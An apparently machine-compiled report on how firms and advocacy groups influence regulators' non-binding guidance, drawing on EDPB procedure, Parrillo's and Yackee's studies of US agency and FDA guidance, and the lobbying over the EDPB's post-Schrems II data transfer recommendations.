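# How industry influences regulators' guidance on technology law, and what this implies for AI safety guidance

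## What regulatory guidance is and how firms try to shape it

Regulators that enforce a technology law usually also publish guidance explaining how they interpret the law or will apply it. Guidance includes guidelines, opinions, codes of practice, answers to common questions and letters. It does not formally bind firms and is a form of soft law, a term for official texts that affect what people do without being legally binding. Because firms and enforcers largely follow guidance, companies and trade groups work hard to influence it.

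Guidance ranks below the laws a legislature passes and the binding rules some regulators can add to fill in the detail, and it creates no duty of its own. For example, Article 48 of the EU's main data protection law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), covers demands for personal data from courts and authorities outside the EU. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, explained in Guidelines 02/2024 when a company in Europe may comply with such a demand. According to the guidelines, foreign judgments do not take effect automatically in Europe, an international agreement will as a rule supply the legal grounds for a transfer, and other grounds may serve in exceptional cases. Authorities can fine a company for breaking the GDPR but not for breaking the guidelines, which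 those same authorities wrote.

In the United States, much guidance starts as a reply to a firm's question. In *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo*, Nicholas Parrillo (2018) described to a committee of the House of Representatives how an office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) answered companies' questions by letter. The letters circulated in the industry, and companies that had never written to the EPA began to rely on them. Agencies that answer questions this way tend to conclude that one public document would be fairer and cheaper than many separate replies. To bind those companies, the EPA would have needed to issue a full regulation through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and answers them at length when it issues the final text. Guidance does not require this procedure, and estimates for various agencies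 put its page count at twenty, forty or even two hundred times that of the regulations.

### Why firms follow texts that do not bind them

Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, based the testimony on a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Most earlier scholars had worked from court cases, and the few who interviewed people had each covered a single field of regulation. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) covers eight fields and draws on interviews with 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, most lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Of the interviewees, 48% worked in industry, 26% were career agency officials and 19% came from NGOs and unions. More than half of the interviewees outside the agencies had previously worked in an agency.

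Firms, these people reported, often feel overwhelming pressure to follow guidance. Parrillo traces the pressure to four features of the regulatory schemes themselves:

- Some firms need a regulator's approval before they can act. A company waiting for a permit that it badly wants will not gamble on delay or refusal by departing from what the agency seems to prefer.
- Some live under constant monitoring. If the law is complex, such a firm will sooner or later break some part of it, so it builds up goodwill in advance, and following guidance is a way to do that.
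- Many now employ compliance officers, whose training and careers give them reason to stay on good terms with the agency.
- Any firm that an agency might prosecute after the fact has to weigh the chance of detection, the cost of the proceeding even if it wins, the chance of losing and the penalty. Where it cannot get a neutral hearing without prohibitive risk, its position resembles that of a defendant in plea bargaining.

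Where these features are weak, firms give guidance less attention. Parrillo's examples include consumer protection cases at the Federal Trade Commission and workplace safety at most employers. Firms may therefore treat the same sort of document almost as law in one field and as a suggestion in another. A technology regulator that licenses products, or supervises the same few firms year after year, can expect firms to follow its guidance. A regulator that only sues occasional offenders should expect less compliance.

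Parrillo found interviewees by asking well-connected people for names, then asking the people they named for more, and interviewed them without a questionnaire. This approach suits a subject that few had explored at first hand. The interviews can explain why a drug company follows a guideline it dislikes, but they can't show how many drug companies do.

Because guidance does not bind, a firm can ask to do things differently, and officials should consider the request with an open mind. In practice they often refuse, because an exception gives one firm an advantage, its competitors protest and then ask for the same, and each request takes staff time. Robert Anthony, in a 1992 article that remains the most cited work on the subject, accused agencies of deliberately using guidance to coerce. Parrillo thinks this is mostly wrong and attributes the refusals to limited resources and the legitimate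 demand for consistency, though some officials do refuse because they are sure the guidance is right. Whatever the reason, a firm with little hope of an exception later has good reason to influence the text while officials are still writing it.

European enforcers have a further reason to stick to guidance because they write it jointly. *Clarity in action* (2026), the EDPB's annual report for 2025, describes the Board's consistency opinions, which comment on decisions that national authorities are about to take, as "authoritative, non-binding" recommendations. The Board issued 29 of these in 2025. Courts may also consult guidance when they interpret a law, though they need not follow it. Parrillo reckons that only a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of American guidance ends up in court, partly because a company that depends on a licence has strong reasons not to sue the agency that grants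 it.

### From request to final text

A firm can try to influence guidance in six ways: asking for guidance or for delay, making written submissions, holding private meetings, working through a sympathetic public authority, going to court, and seeking new legislation. These options become available at different stages of a guideline's life. The EDPB's procedure is a convenient example because most of it is documented.

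Under Article 70(1)(e) of the GDPR, the EDPB takes up a question on its own initiative or at the request of one of its members or the European Commission, the EU's executive. Companies cannot make such a request, so a company that wants a guideline needs a sympathetic public authority, usually a national regulator or the Commission, to ask on its behalf. American firms can ask regulators directly, and they do. Parrillo guesses that most firms in most industries want guidance most of the time; a lawyer for home appliance manufacturers said that without it they would be "cast adrift". Whoever asks also frames the question, and a firm that expects a bad answer can ask the regulator to wait. The EDPB has recently opened this first stage to outsiders a little. In *The Helsinki Statement on enhanced clarity, support and engagement* (2025) it promised to engage with them early, and that November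 it asked organisations which compliance templates they would like.

Drafting comes next and happens in private. Under the EDPB's *Rules of Procedure* (2022), one or more rapporteurs, usually national authorities, prepare the text with an expert subgroup of staff from the authorities and the Board's secretariat. The subgroup looks for consensus and votes if it finds none. Only members, observers, and invited experts and guests may attend, and the Board can decide to keep a discussion confidential. Private meetings matter most at this stage, and a company without an invitation needs a national official who will present its argument to the subgroup. US agencies have more freedom. They can call stakeholders they already know, hold a workshop or use an advisory committee. Parrillo points out that when only a few firms hold the relevant knowledge, a few calls may provide technical information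 as good as a public consultation would, at much lower cost. This is a sensible way to save resources, but it also lets those firms make their case before others do.

The Board next votes on a draft. It tries for consensus, and otherwise needs a simple majority of all members entitled to vote, so a tie defeats the draft and an absence without a delegated vote has the same effect as a vote against. A draft can matter as much as a final document. Some US agencies have left drafts unfinished for years because they lacked the staff to work through the comments, and firms followed the drafts anyway because they took them as a sign of what the agency wanted.

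Firms make written submissions during public consultations, and the law on these differs sharply between the EU and the United States. Under Article 70(4) of the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) must, "where appropriate", consult interested parties, give them a reasonable period to comment and publish the results, subject to confidentiality rules. The Board therefore decides when to consult, and it sets the method and length of each consultation case by case. It launched five consultations on draft guidance in 2025. According to the EDPB's *Public consultations in the context of Article 70 GDPR* (2025), staff screen contributions only to block spam and other unauthorised material, then publish them on the website.

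American agencies mostly have no duty to consult the public on guidance. The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind notice and comment, exempts "general statements of policy" and "interpretative rules", which together cover all forms of guidance. The justification is that a firm can argue its case later, when the agency applies the guidance to it, but Parrillo found officials reluctant to be flexible at that point. Agencies may consult voluntarily, and the Food and Drug Administration has an unusually open procedure for doing so. Across the government, though, the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Guidance on Regulatory Guidance* records no uniform process or common strategy for involving the public. Parrillo opposes a general duty to consult because consultation takes staff time, and an agency without enough of it may stop issuing guidance and decide case by case, leaving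 firms with less information than before.

After the consultation, the rapporteurs work comments into a final text, which the Board adopts. It adopted the final version of Guidelines 02/2024 on 4 June 2025. The new version covered two situations that respondents had raised or that their comments had brought to light. In one, the foreign demand goes to a processor, a firm that handles data on another's behalf. In the other, it goes to a parent company abroad, which then asks its European subsidiary for the data.

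Companies can still contest guidance after it is adopted, either in court or by seeking new legislation. Lawyers dispute whether a court may review a non-binding text. The EDPB was a party to 15 cases before the EU courts in 2025. Companies had brought ten of them, nine by Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp and one by TikTok. Most of these challenge the Board's binding decisions rather than its guidance. Companies may seek new legislation because guidance on an article of law is of little use once the legislature has rewritten the article. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a 2025 proposal to simplify EU digital rules, gave them that chance in data protection, and the Board had to defend its reading of the GDPR and the GDPR itself at the same time.

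### Capture or useful knowledge

One theory is that all this may favour business because few other people are paying attention. Few journalists cover a draft guideline on data processors and few voters will ever hear of it, so the people who read it closely tend to be those with money at stake and lawyers available. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens with binding US rules. Groups that represent the general public struggle to stay involved when the issues are detailed and technical, because they cannot easily turn them into risks that donors and the media will recognise. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, followed a complete set of EPA rules on toxic air emissions through their whole life. They argue that interest groups engage unequally at the obscure stages, including the talks before a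 proposal and the renegotiation after the final rule, and that this affects what the rules contain.

Steven Croley, whom Wagner and colleagues cite as an opposing view, argues that few regulatory decisions with significant stakes escape public attention completely. That may be true of a major pollution rule with a compulsory comment period, but it is less plausible for guidance, which in the United States may have no public stage at all.

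Wagner's theory of information capture holds that a party can gain influence because a regulator depends on the technical information it supplies or cannot cope with the volume. US law requires an agency writing a binding rule to consider everything people send in, without requiring them to be brief. Letters, calls, meetings, formal comments and petitions pile up on overstretched staff. Groups with less money drop out, and the agency loses criticism that might have separated the important points from the padding. A party can therefore win by wearing down its opponents without convincing them. In Wagner's account, this can happen even if officials are neither weak nor friendly to industry and firms intend no harm.

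Flooding regulators with material probably works less well for guidance, since an American agency that doesn't have to reply can stop reading. But regulators depend on firms' knowledge just as much. A regulator who has never run a payment system or trained a large AI model has to learn how it works from someone, usually an employee of a company with an interest in the outcome.

Laurence Tai defends industry's role, arguing that pollution standards would be worse without it because regulators would miss creative alternatives that serve the public better. Tai would have firms active throughout the making of a rule, not just in the comment period. Wagner's *Holding Tight to the Reigns in Harnessing Industry Influence* sets out this case in order to answer it. Firms also complain that the process can be unfair. If guidance binds them in practice, an agency that issues it without consultation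 has made a rule without giving them a say, and lobbying looks like a poor substitute for the hearing they should have had.

This is a good argument for giving firms a hearing before guidance takes effect, but it applies equally to patients, users and workers, which may be more than its supporters want. Guidance can also relax the law, for instance by declaring some conduct a low priority for enforcement. Parrillo observes that the people whom the law protects will almost never appear in the individual cases where an agency applies such a document, so their one real chance to object is while it is being written. The remaining disagreement is about whether these people take part, and whether a regulator who hears mostly from companies can make up for their absence.

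### What can change, and who changed it

Pressure on guidance can change its wording, scope, timing or legal force, and a single case may involve several of these changes. New wording can make a passage clearer or softer. A change in scope affects which firms, products or situations the text covers. Timing changes when a regulator publishes late, allows a longer transition or leaves a draft unfinished. Legal force changes when a court annuls the text, a legislature overrides it, or the regulator rewrites a firm statement as a suggestion.

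Distinguishing clarifications from policy changes matters because a common error is to treat the total number of changes as a measure of influence. *When Will They Listen*, by Shapiro, examined how US agencies responded to comments on proposed binding rules. Comments that asked only for clearer language led to changes more than half the time, while comments that asked for a different policy succeeded at a significantly lower rate. A trade group could therefore have most of its requests granted but get none of the policy changes it cared about. The revisions to Guidelines 02/2024 were mostly clarifications. They helped more companies understand how the guidelines applied to them but, judging by the Board's account, did not change the Board's position.

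The usual way to detect influence is to compare the draft guidance with the final version and check whether the changes match requests in the submissions. The evidence comes from the consultation record, which includes the published draft, the submissions, any summary by the regulator and the final text. This method measures preference attainment, or how far the outcome agrees with what a group asked for, but it does not show that the group caused the outcome. The regulator may have already planned the change, a consumer group may have asked for the same thing, or a court may have ruled in the meantime.

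The method can also miss influence that did occur. If a company persuades the rapporteur in a private meeting months before anything is public, the draft already contains what the company wanted. The company then submits a short statement of support, the final text does not change, and the comparison shows no influence, although the company got everything it wanted. The method would also miss influence that led a regulator to quietly drop a guideline, because there would be no draft to compare.

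Outsiders also can't take requests at face value. Experienced lobbyists know roughly what a regulator will concede, and if they ask only for that, their success rate will look high. Others open with demands they expect to lose, and seem to have failed even when they got what they wanted. Internal documents can show which strategy a lobbyist was using, but submissions seldom can.

The strongest evidence of industry influence is a dated record of the request together with the regulator's own reason for the change. Until recently, the EDPB often didn't give its reasons, so others had to infer them. In its Helsinki Statement it promised to report publicly on the main outcomes of consultations, and according to its *Annual Report 2025 Executive Summary* (2026) it now does so systematically. To learn about meetings, researchers usually have to request access to documents, and the EDPB received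 20 such requests in 2025. Older cases are harder to study because the EDPB keeps contributions on its website for at most five years. After that they go, in principle, to the EU's historical archives, which open to the public after thirty years.

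## US drug and device guidance: 41 policies compared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs and many medical devices may go on sale, publishes the drafts, comments and final texts of its more important guidance, so researchers can compare them. It also makes binding rules through notice and comment. In *Hidden Politics* (2020), Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, compared lobbying on the two kinds of text within the agency and found that interest groups had more success when they lobbied on guidance than on binding rules.

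### How the FDA writes guidance

The FDA adopted written procedures for guidance in the 1990s, partly in response to critics, and Congress put many of them into the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. The act requires the agency to state that its guidance is advisory and to let the public take part in writing important documents. No other federal agency had a statutory duty to take comments on guidance as of Yackee's 2021 report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government.

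FDA regulations sort guidance into two levels. Level 1 covers first interpretations of a legal requirement, changes that are more than minor, complex scientific issues and highly controversial issues, according to the passage quoted in the International Bar Association's *FDA's Departure from conventional policymaking procedures*. The FDA publishes these documents in draft, usually takes comments for 60 days and then issues a final text. Level 2 covers smaller changes, which take effect at once. People can comment afterwards, and the FDA posts a new version if it decides to revise.

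According to *EMA and FDA psychiatric drug trial guidelines*, companies may send the FDA their own draft guidance before the agency publishes one. The FDA also publishes a yearly list of the guidance it plans to write, so companies know when to start.

The FDA doesn't have to answer comments on guidance, as it does with comments on binding rules, and it has rejected a proposal that it should. So when a trade association's suggestion appears in the final text, neither the association nor a researcher can tell whether its letter was the reason.

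The FDA has also looked for ways to use the draft stage less. In January 2024 it published a plan to consider putting more Level 1 guidance into effect before public comment and moving more documents into Level 2. *Industry advises FDA not to issue more guidances without public comment* (Schneider, 2024) reported that industry groups objected, which is some evidence that companies think their comments are useful. The International Bar Association article criticises a newer practice, in which the FDA announces policies in restricted-access journal articles with no formal way to comment.

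### The comparison

Yackee chose 41 policies that the FDA finalised between the start of 2009 and the end of 2014. Twenty had begun as proposed binding rules and 21 as Level 1 draft guidance. She took basic facts about each policy from government databases. A professional firm then telephoned organisations that had commented and obtained 227 responses, a 38% response rate, which implies that it approached about 600. The callers asked how much public attention the policy had received, how technical it was, whether scientists agreed about it and how much the organisation thought it had influenced the policy.

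Two graduate students read the comments and the FDA's texts and coded by hand how far each organisation had succeeded. An organisation counted as successful if the policy had moved at all towards one of its top requests.

Suppose a draft recommends that makers of glucose monitors test each new model on 300 patients. A trade association asks the FDA to cut the number to 100 and to accept data from older models. The final text recommends 250 patients and does not mention older data. Under such a measure, the association counts as successful because the text moved in its direction, even though it obtained only a quarter of the reduction it wanted and nothing on its other request. A patients' group that had asked for 400 would count as unsuccessful. The association would have been unsuccessful too if the FDA had kept the number at 300 and ignored the older data.

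Yackee then compared guidance with rules using a statistical model that controlled for public attention, complexity, the number of comments, the organisations' other lobbying and organisation type. The probability of some movement towards an organisation's top request was almost 30 percent higher for guidance than for rules.

Yackee's report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government does not specify whether the 30% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If an organisation had a 40% chance of success with a binding rule, a relative increase of 30% would give it a 52% chance with guidance, while an increase of 30 percentage points would give it 70%. Read literally, the figure is a relative increase, but researchers often write "percent" when they mean percentage points. Either way, organisations were more likely to succeed with guidance than with binding rules.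 This was also true when Yackee used the organisations' own view of whether they had succeeded instead of the coders' judgement.

The survey asked organisations where they generally had a better chance of influencing the FDA. Guidance was chosen by 51% and binding rules by 35%, while the rest volunteered both or neither. When asked how likely that better chance was, 34% of those who chose guidance said "very" or "extremely", compared with 17% of those who chose rules. Large organisations and those in the Washington area were no more likely than others to prefer guidance, but drug companies and their representatives were significantly more likely to.

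Many of the same organisations thought the FDA relied too much on guidance. In the survey, 42% of respondents said the agency "often" or "nearly always" used guidance when it should have made a binding rule, and organisations with more experience of commenting were more likely to say so. A company may find guidance easier to change and still prefer a rule, because with a rule it gets a written answer to its objections and a better chance of challenging the result in court.

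### Other explanations for the gap

Yackee attributes the result to fewer people following guidance, which gives officials more freedom to accommodate the groups that do. This is plausible, but there could be other reasons for the result.

The FDA did not choose between guidance and rules at random. A congressional aide who followed the agency closely said that it made policy through guidance unless a statute forced it to do otherwise. If so, Congress had probably ordered several of the 20 rules, and it may have settled part of their content in advance, including points that officials then could not concede. Allowing for public attention and complexity does not remove this difference between the rules and the guidance.

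Proposed rules may also be closer to final than draft guidance when they are published. Since 1981, the White House has reviewed important rules before agencies publish them, so officials have already argued over the text and may be less willing to reopen it. Courts can also strike down a final rule that departs too far from the proposal, because the public had no chance to comment on the new version. Agencies therefore have a legal reason to keep changes to a rule modest, and much less reason to do so with guidance. If FDA staff treat a draft guideline as a first attempt, it will change more after comments even if nobody is exploiting public indifference.

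The "some movement" measure also counts a small adjustment the same as a complete reversal. Technical guidance contains many details that officials can easily change, and Shapiro found that clarifications are the easiest requests to win. Guidance could therefore score higher partly because it gives organisations more small things to ask for.

Counting by organisation also means that when ten device makers ask for the same change and the FDA agrees, one decision counts as ten successes. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns on binding rules, avoids this by grouping organisations into coalitions and coding by hand whether each coalition got the outcome it sought. This is also a stricter test than whether the rule moved in the direction the coalition wanted.

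The sample is a small part of the FDA's guidance. According to an FDA report, the agency published an average of 173 guidance documents a year with a formal notice between 2011 and 2019, up from 101 a year between 2005 and 2010. The sample is even less representative of other agencies, few of which have as much power over the companies they regulate. Yackee's result is therefore good evidence that commenting on FDA guidance can work, but a poor basis for estimating how often companies succeed with a telecoms or data protection regulator.

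The headline result covers organisations of all kinds, so it also doesn't show that businesses are more successful than other groups. A medical society or patients' group that commented on guidance would count in the same way as a drug company. The survey suggests that drug companies are more confident in their influence over guidance, but that doesn't show they have more success.

Comments also arrive late in the process. An earlier article, *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee, 2012), examined conversations off the public record before an agency proposes a binding rule. Lobbyists may use these conversations to shape a proposal or keep a subject off the agency's agenda. The FDA's openness to outside drafts gives companies similar opportunities with guidance, but the 41 policies can't show what companies gained this way.

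### Who succeeds with binding rules

Researchers have studied binding rules for longer than guidance, and have written more about whether business has more influence than other groups. In *A Bias toward Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined influence during notice and comment. Businesses appeared to submit the most influential comments, according to the summary in the IBM Center for The Business of Government report. Most comments came from interest groups and the organisations that the rules would regulate, and ordinary citizens seldom took part.

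Firms can also lobby the White House. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, reviews significant rules before they take effect, and interest groups can press for changes during the review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that had gone through this review. They used a selection model, a statistical method that accounts for the cases not being a random sample. Lobbying was associated with changes to the rules. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

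This is stronger evidence of a business advantage than anything in the FDA study, because it compares the two kinds of group directly and covers many agencies. It is weaker evidence on whether lobbyists got what they wanted, because the main result concerns change during the review, and a rule can change for reasons unrelated to a lobbyist's request. Haeder and Yackee add examples in which groups seem to have affected the content of particular rules, but they claim only that this happens at times. In a plain-language summary of the research, Haeder and Yackee (2015) criticised scholars and judges for concentrating on notice and comment, the most visible part of the process.

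White House review has mattered much less for FDA guidance. President Bush formally extended it to significant guidance in 2007, and the practice continued after President Obama revoked Bush's order. Yet the Mercatus Center's *Where Is the OIRA Oversight of FDA Guidance Documents?* found 444 final FDA guidance documents issued after the Bush order and only one FDA notice that the White House listed as reviewed. A company unhappy with an FDA guideline had little prospect of White House review and had to persuade the agency, so we can't assume the Haeder and Yackee finding applies to guidance. The lack of review also removes a check on whatever companies obtain from agency staff.

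### Attempts to open up guidance

American reformers have mostly tried to spread a version of the FDA's procedure to other agencies. OMB's *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* (2007) directed departments to publish their significant guidance online and take comments on it, before or after adoption. For guidance with very large economic effects, it recommended publishing a draft and responding to comments in writing. The bulletin left out independent agencies, and little guidance counted as significant. Agencies also had a reason to avoid the label, because it brought extra work. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that compliance varied considerably among the four departments it examined.

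President Trump went further in October 2019 with Executive Order 13891. It required executive agencies to put all guidance in force into a searchable database and to let the public petition for a document's withdrawal. For significant guidance, agencies had to take comments for at least 30 days before adoption and publish a response. The response requirement would have filled the main gap in the FDA's procedure by giving commenters and researchers the agency's reasons.

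The order had little time to work because President Biden revoked it on 20 January 2021, about 15 months after Trump signed it. Yackee checked the websites of all the cabinet departments in early February 2021 and described the results in the IBM Center for The Business of Government report. The Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, had searchable databases. Housing and Urban Development had an unsearchable list that mixed in legal opinions. The Treasury had a page where it promised to provide links once its databases existed.

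Some agencies had also written the order's requirements into their own regulations, which had to be repealed separately. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), a survey for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, counts 32 departments and agencies that adopted such rules and 22 that revoked them under Biden. HHS issued its rule in December 2020, proposed repealing it in October 2021 (HHS, 2021), and repealed it in July 2022.

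Yackee proposes keeping the database and changing the timing of comments. The proposals include a common definition of guidance, one website for the whole government, an archive updated twice a year and alerts when agencies issue or withdraw a document. Major guidance would take effect immediately and then stay open for comment for 30 days, after which the agency would have to publish a response. This would address the complaint that consultation slows guidance down, and it would stop regulators from leaving drafts unfinished for years while firms treat them as final.

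The drawback is that an agency may be less willing to change a text already in force, particularly once companies have spent money complying with it. Commenters who now influence FDA drafts could lose some of that influence, which helps explain why industry disliked the FDA's 2024 idea. People outside industry could also lose influence if officials settled the text with a few well-connected companies before publishing it. The written response would help with this only if it also covered the agency's earlier meetings, which Yackee's proposal does not require.

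### The position in 2026

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's revocation. *Notice & Comment*, a *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, lists the 2019 guidance order among those affected. But cancelling a revocation does not clearly revive the original order, and agencies that had repealed their own rules would need to adopt new ones. In January 2026, HHS still cited the 2007 bulletin on its guidance page.

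OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) also extends White House control by requiring historically independent agencies to submit draft regulatory actions for review before publishing them. These agencies include the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, which matter a great deal to technology companies. If the White House reviews their guidance, companies could gain a second chance to lobby, which they rarely had with the FDA.

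Congress has concentrated on making guidance easier to find and more clearly labeled. The Guidance Out Of Darkness (GOOD) Act would require agencies to post all their guidance in one place. The House passed its version in 2025, and *Committee sets vote on regulations, permitting bills* (Quiñones, 2026) reported that a Senate committee had scheduled a vote on the Senate version for August 2026. The *Guidance Clarity Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which left committee in November 2025, would require agencies to attach a statement to certain guidance. Neither bill would give the public a right to comment on drafts.

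Even the amount of guidance in force is uncertain. Crews counted 108,000 documents in 2024 and 70,410 in 2025, whereas the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* (2026) puts the total at almost 110,000 in the summer of 2022 and roughly the same since. Crews's organisation and the Foundation both campaign against excessive regulation, so political differences don't explain the gap. Crews worked from what was left of the databases built under the 2019 order, so the count could have fallen because agencies withdrew guidance or merely because they stopped maintaining the web pages.

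## European guidance on data transfers after the Schrems II ruling, 2020–2021

The consultation record lets us study the EDPB's guidance on sending personal data abroad more closely than Yackee could study each of the 41 FDA policies. That guidance also attracted far more lobbying than most, from both sides.

### The ruling

In July 2020 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, about Facebook sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could demand it. The judgment, known as Schrems II, struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement under which many companies sent data to the US. It upheld standard contractual clauses, contract terms approved by the European Commission in which a foreign recipient promises to protect the data. Because a contract can't bind a foreign government, the Court required each exporter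 to check whether law or practice in the destination country undermined the clauses, and if so to add "supplementary measures" or stop the transfer. It did not specify what those measures could be. *Recommendations of the EDPB Further to the CJEU's Schrems II Judgment* (Ronco, Gerlach and Farmer, 2020) explained to business readers that companies needed the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to tell them how to judge a foreign legal system and which measures would make up for its defects.

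### The draft

The EDPB acted on its own initiative and adopted a draft of its *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* on 10 November 2020. Exporters could rely on the draft at once, although the consultation ran until 21 December. The recommendations set out six steps, and most of the dispute concerned the third, in which the exporter assesses the destination country's law.

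The Board wanted exporters to base this assessment mainly on published legislation. Where legislation was lacking, they could consider other objective factors but should "not rely on subjective ones such as the likelihood of public authorities' access". The Board's US example was just as strict. The Court had found that Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which obliges communications providers to hand over data, went beyond what EU law allows. The Board concluded that if a US recipient fell under Section 702, an exporter could use the clauses only with technical measures that made access "impossible or ineffective", even if the agencies had never shown interest in that kind of data.

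The draft let exporters use precedents and practice as evidence that an authority would seek access to data, but gave them no equivalent way to show that it would not.

The Board then described seven use cases. In five, encryption or similar techniques could protect the data. The other two covered cloud services that need to read the data they process, and companies abroad, often in the same corporate group, that read European data for shared business purposes. Encryption doesn't help in these two cases because the recipient has to hold the key, and the Board was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" if the foreign authorities' powers went too far.

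A Danish furniture maker might use an American customer support company whose staff must read customers' names and orders. Under the draft guidance, the furniture maker would have to stop sending the support company this data if it fell under Section 702, even if the orders were mundane. *Schrems III* (2020), a commentary published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, concluded that regular transfers would almost always be unlawful if anyone in the destination country could read the data.

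### The submissions

The EDPB received 195 submissions on its draft from companies, trade associations, civil liberties groups, academics, private individuals and BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations. Submission 51 arrived on 18 December, so roughly three quarters of the total must have arrived in the last four days or so. The Danish Chamber of Commerce and Danish ICT Industry Association (2021) complained that the EDPB had waited too long to consult and then allowed too little time, and argued that the draft went much further than the Court.

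Other business groups made the same legal argument. The technology association DIGITALEUROPE argued in its *Response to draft EDPB Recommendations on supplementary measures for personal data transfers* (2020) that the Board had fundamentally misread the ruling. CCIA (2020), which represents computer and communications companies, objected that the draft departed from the GDPR's risk-based approach and would prevent most transfers. AmCham EU, which speaks for American companies in Europe, put a risk-based approach first among its five recommendations.

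Many submissions also warned of data localisation, meaning that companies would have to keep European data in Europe. *Methodology for Research on EDPB Comments*, by Swire and Kennedy-Mayo, found that about 25% of the 195 submissions raised this concern. Their lists contain 50 submissions, of which 21 use the word "localisation" and 29 describe something similar. Their team searched every submission for the word and for related phrases such as "digital island", read the surrounding text and skimmed the rest for anything the search had missed. They set aside about five submissions that were not in English.

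Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo were not neutral, because one of the 50 submissions they listed was their own, submission 170, which set out five concerns about localisation. But they published the passage behind nearly every entry, so readers can check their judgement. The entry for noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group that Schrems founded, is doubtful. They included it because noyb's submission described EU law as a de facto export ban on personal data, but noyb was defending the ban.

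Of the 50 submissions that mentioned localisation, the register lists 31 as coming from business associations and nine from companies or other business organisations. The true business share is a little higher, because the register lists the American Chamber of Commerce in Romania as a non-governmental organisation and its Slovenian counterpart as a professional association. These figures don't show how many of all 195 submissions came from business.

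Some business groups submitted almost identical text. Employers of Poland and the Spanish technology association AMETIC both warned that the Recommendations would "force many aspects of EU commerce and society into a pre-Internet era". AmCham, an American chamber of commerce, and SAPIE, a Slovak innovation alliance, used the same sentence in a joint submission. Ecommerce Europe (2020) changed "many aspects" to "many data operations". The Polish Confederation Lewiatan ran two sentences of the passage together ungrammatically, which suggests hurried copying. According to the EDPB's register, Employers of Poland filed on 30 November, so the text was circulating at least three weeks before the deadline.

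The organisations probably worked from a shared template, though it is unclear from the wording alone who wrote it. Trade associations routinely share drafts, and a repeated argument can still be correct. But counting these five submissions as independent assessments of what the draft would do overstates how many organisations reached that view for themselves. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo's 50 include neither Ecommerce Europe's submission nor the joint AmCham and SAPIE one, although "pre-internet era" was one of the phrases they looked for. Their 25% figure therefore slightly undercounts submissions and overcounts separate opinions.

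Industry groups also coordinated openly. AmCham EU (2020) published a global business statement on the day the consultation closed. At least eleven of the statement's signatories, including the US Chamber of Commerce, techUK and CCIA, also filed their own submissions. Orgalim's *Safeguarding data flows* (2020) announced a joint letter from Orgalim, which represents European technology industries, and 17 other European associations.

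In January 2021, three weeks after the consultation closed, the Bulgarian Industrial Association also sent the joint letter to the chairman of Bulgaria's data protection authority. In its *01/2020 Recommendations of the European Data Protection Committee* (2021), the association asked for the letter to be taken into account in the Board's plenary meetings, where national authorities vote on the final text. This request is public because the association posted it online. Similar approaches to other national authorities would not appear in the consultation record.

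### noyb's submission

Business groups thought the draft too strict, but noyb supported its general direction and wanted the Board to close what noyb saw as gaps. It pointed out that EU law had for 25 years prohibited transfers by default and allowed them as exceptions, so an exporter that could not guarantee adequate protection was obliged to stop transferring data.

noyb's sharpest objection was to paragraph 53 of the European Data Protection Board's draft, which said that exporters should notify their regulator if they decided to continue transferring data even though the recipient could not keep its commitments. noyb feared that companies would read this as a choice between stopping and reporting themselves. It doubted that many would report, since they would be admitting a breach that carries fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover.

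noyb also wanted more enforcement. It knew of no transfer that anyone had suspended since the ruling, and observed that many in industry expected regulators to wait and see. It asked the Board to write that authorities have a "duty", not merely a "power", to stop unlawful transfers. It worried, too, that companies would treat documentation as a substitute for compliance, having asked 33 of them about their transfers and found that they regularly failed to give a legal basis. According to DataGuidance, a compliance information service, noyb also asked the Board to reaffirm that exporters could not take a risk-based approach to transfers, which was the opposite of industry's main request.

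### From draft to final

The Board adopted the final version on 18 June 2021 (EDPB, 2021). It removed the sentence about subjective factors and instead allowed exporters to consider the "documented practical experience of the importer with relevant prior instances of requests" from public authorities. Even where a problematic law might cover the data, an exporter could transfer it without extra measures if the exporter had "no reason to believe" that the authorities would apply the law to its data or its recipient in practice.

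The Board attached strict conditions. The exporter must explain its reasoning in a detailed report, which its legal representative should endorse. The recipient's experience with government requests for data counts only if local law allows the recipient to disclose such requests and other reliable evidence supports it, such as the experience of similar companies, court cases or reports by oversight bodies. The absence of past requests can never be decisive on its own.

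The Danish furniture maker could now keep its American support company if it could show that the company had received no Section 702 requests and was free to say so, and that companies handling similar data had received none either. If the evidence showed that Section 702 was applied to such data in practice, the furniture maker would have to stop sending it, because the Board still knew of no technical measure that would protect data the recipient had to read.

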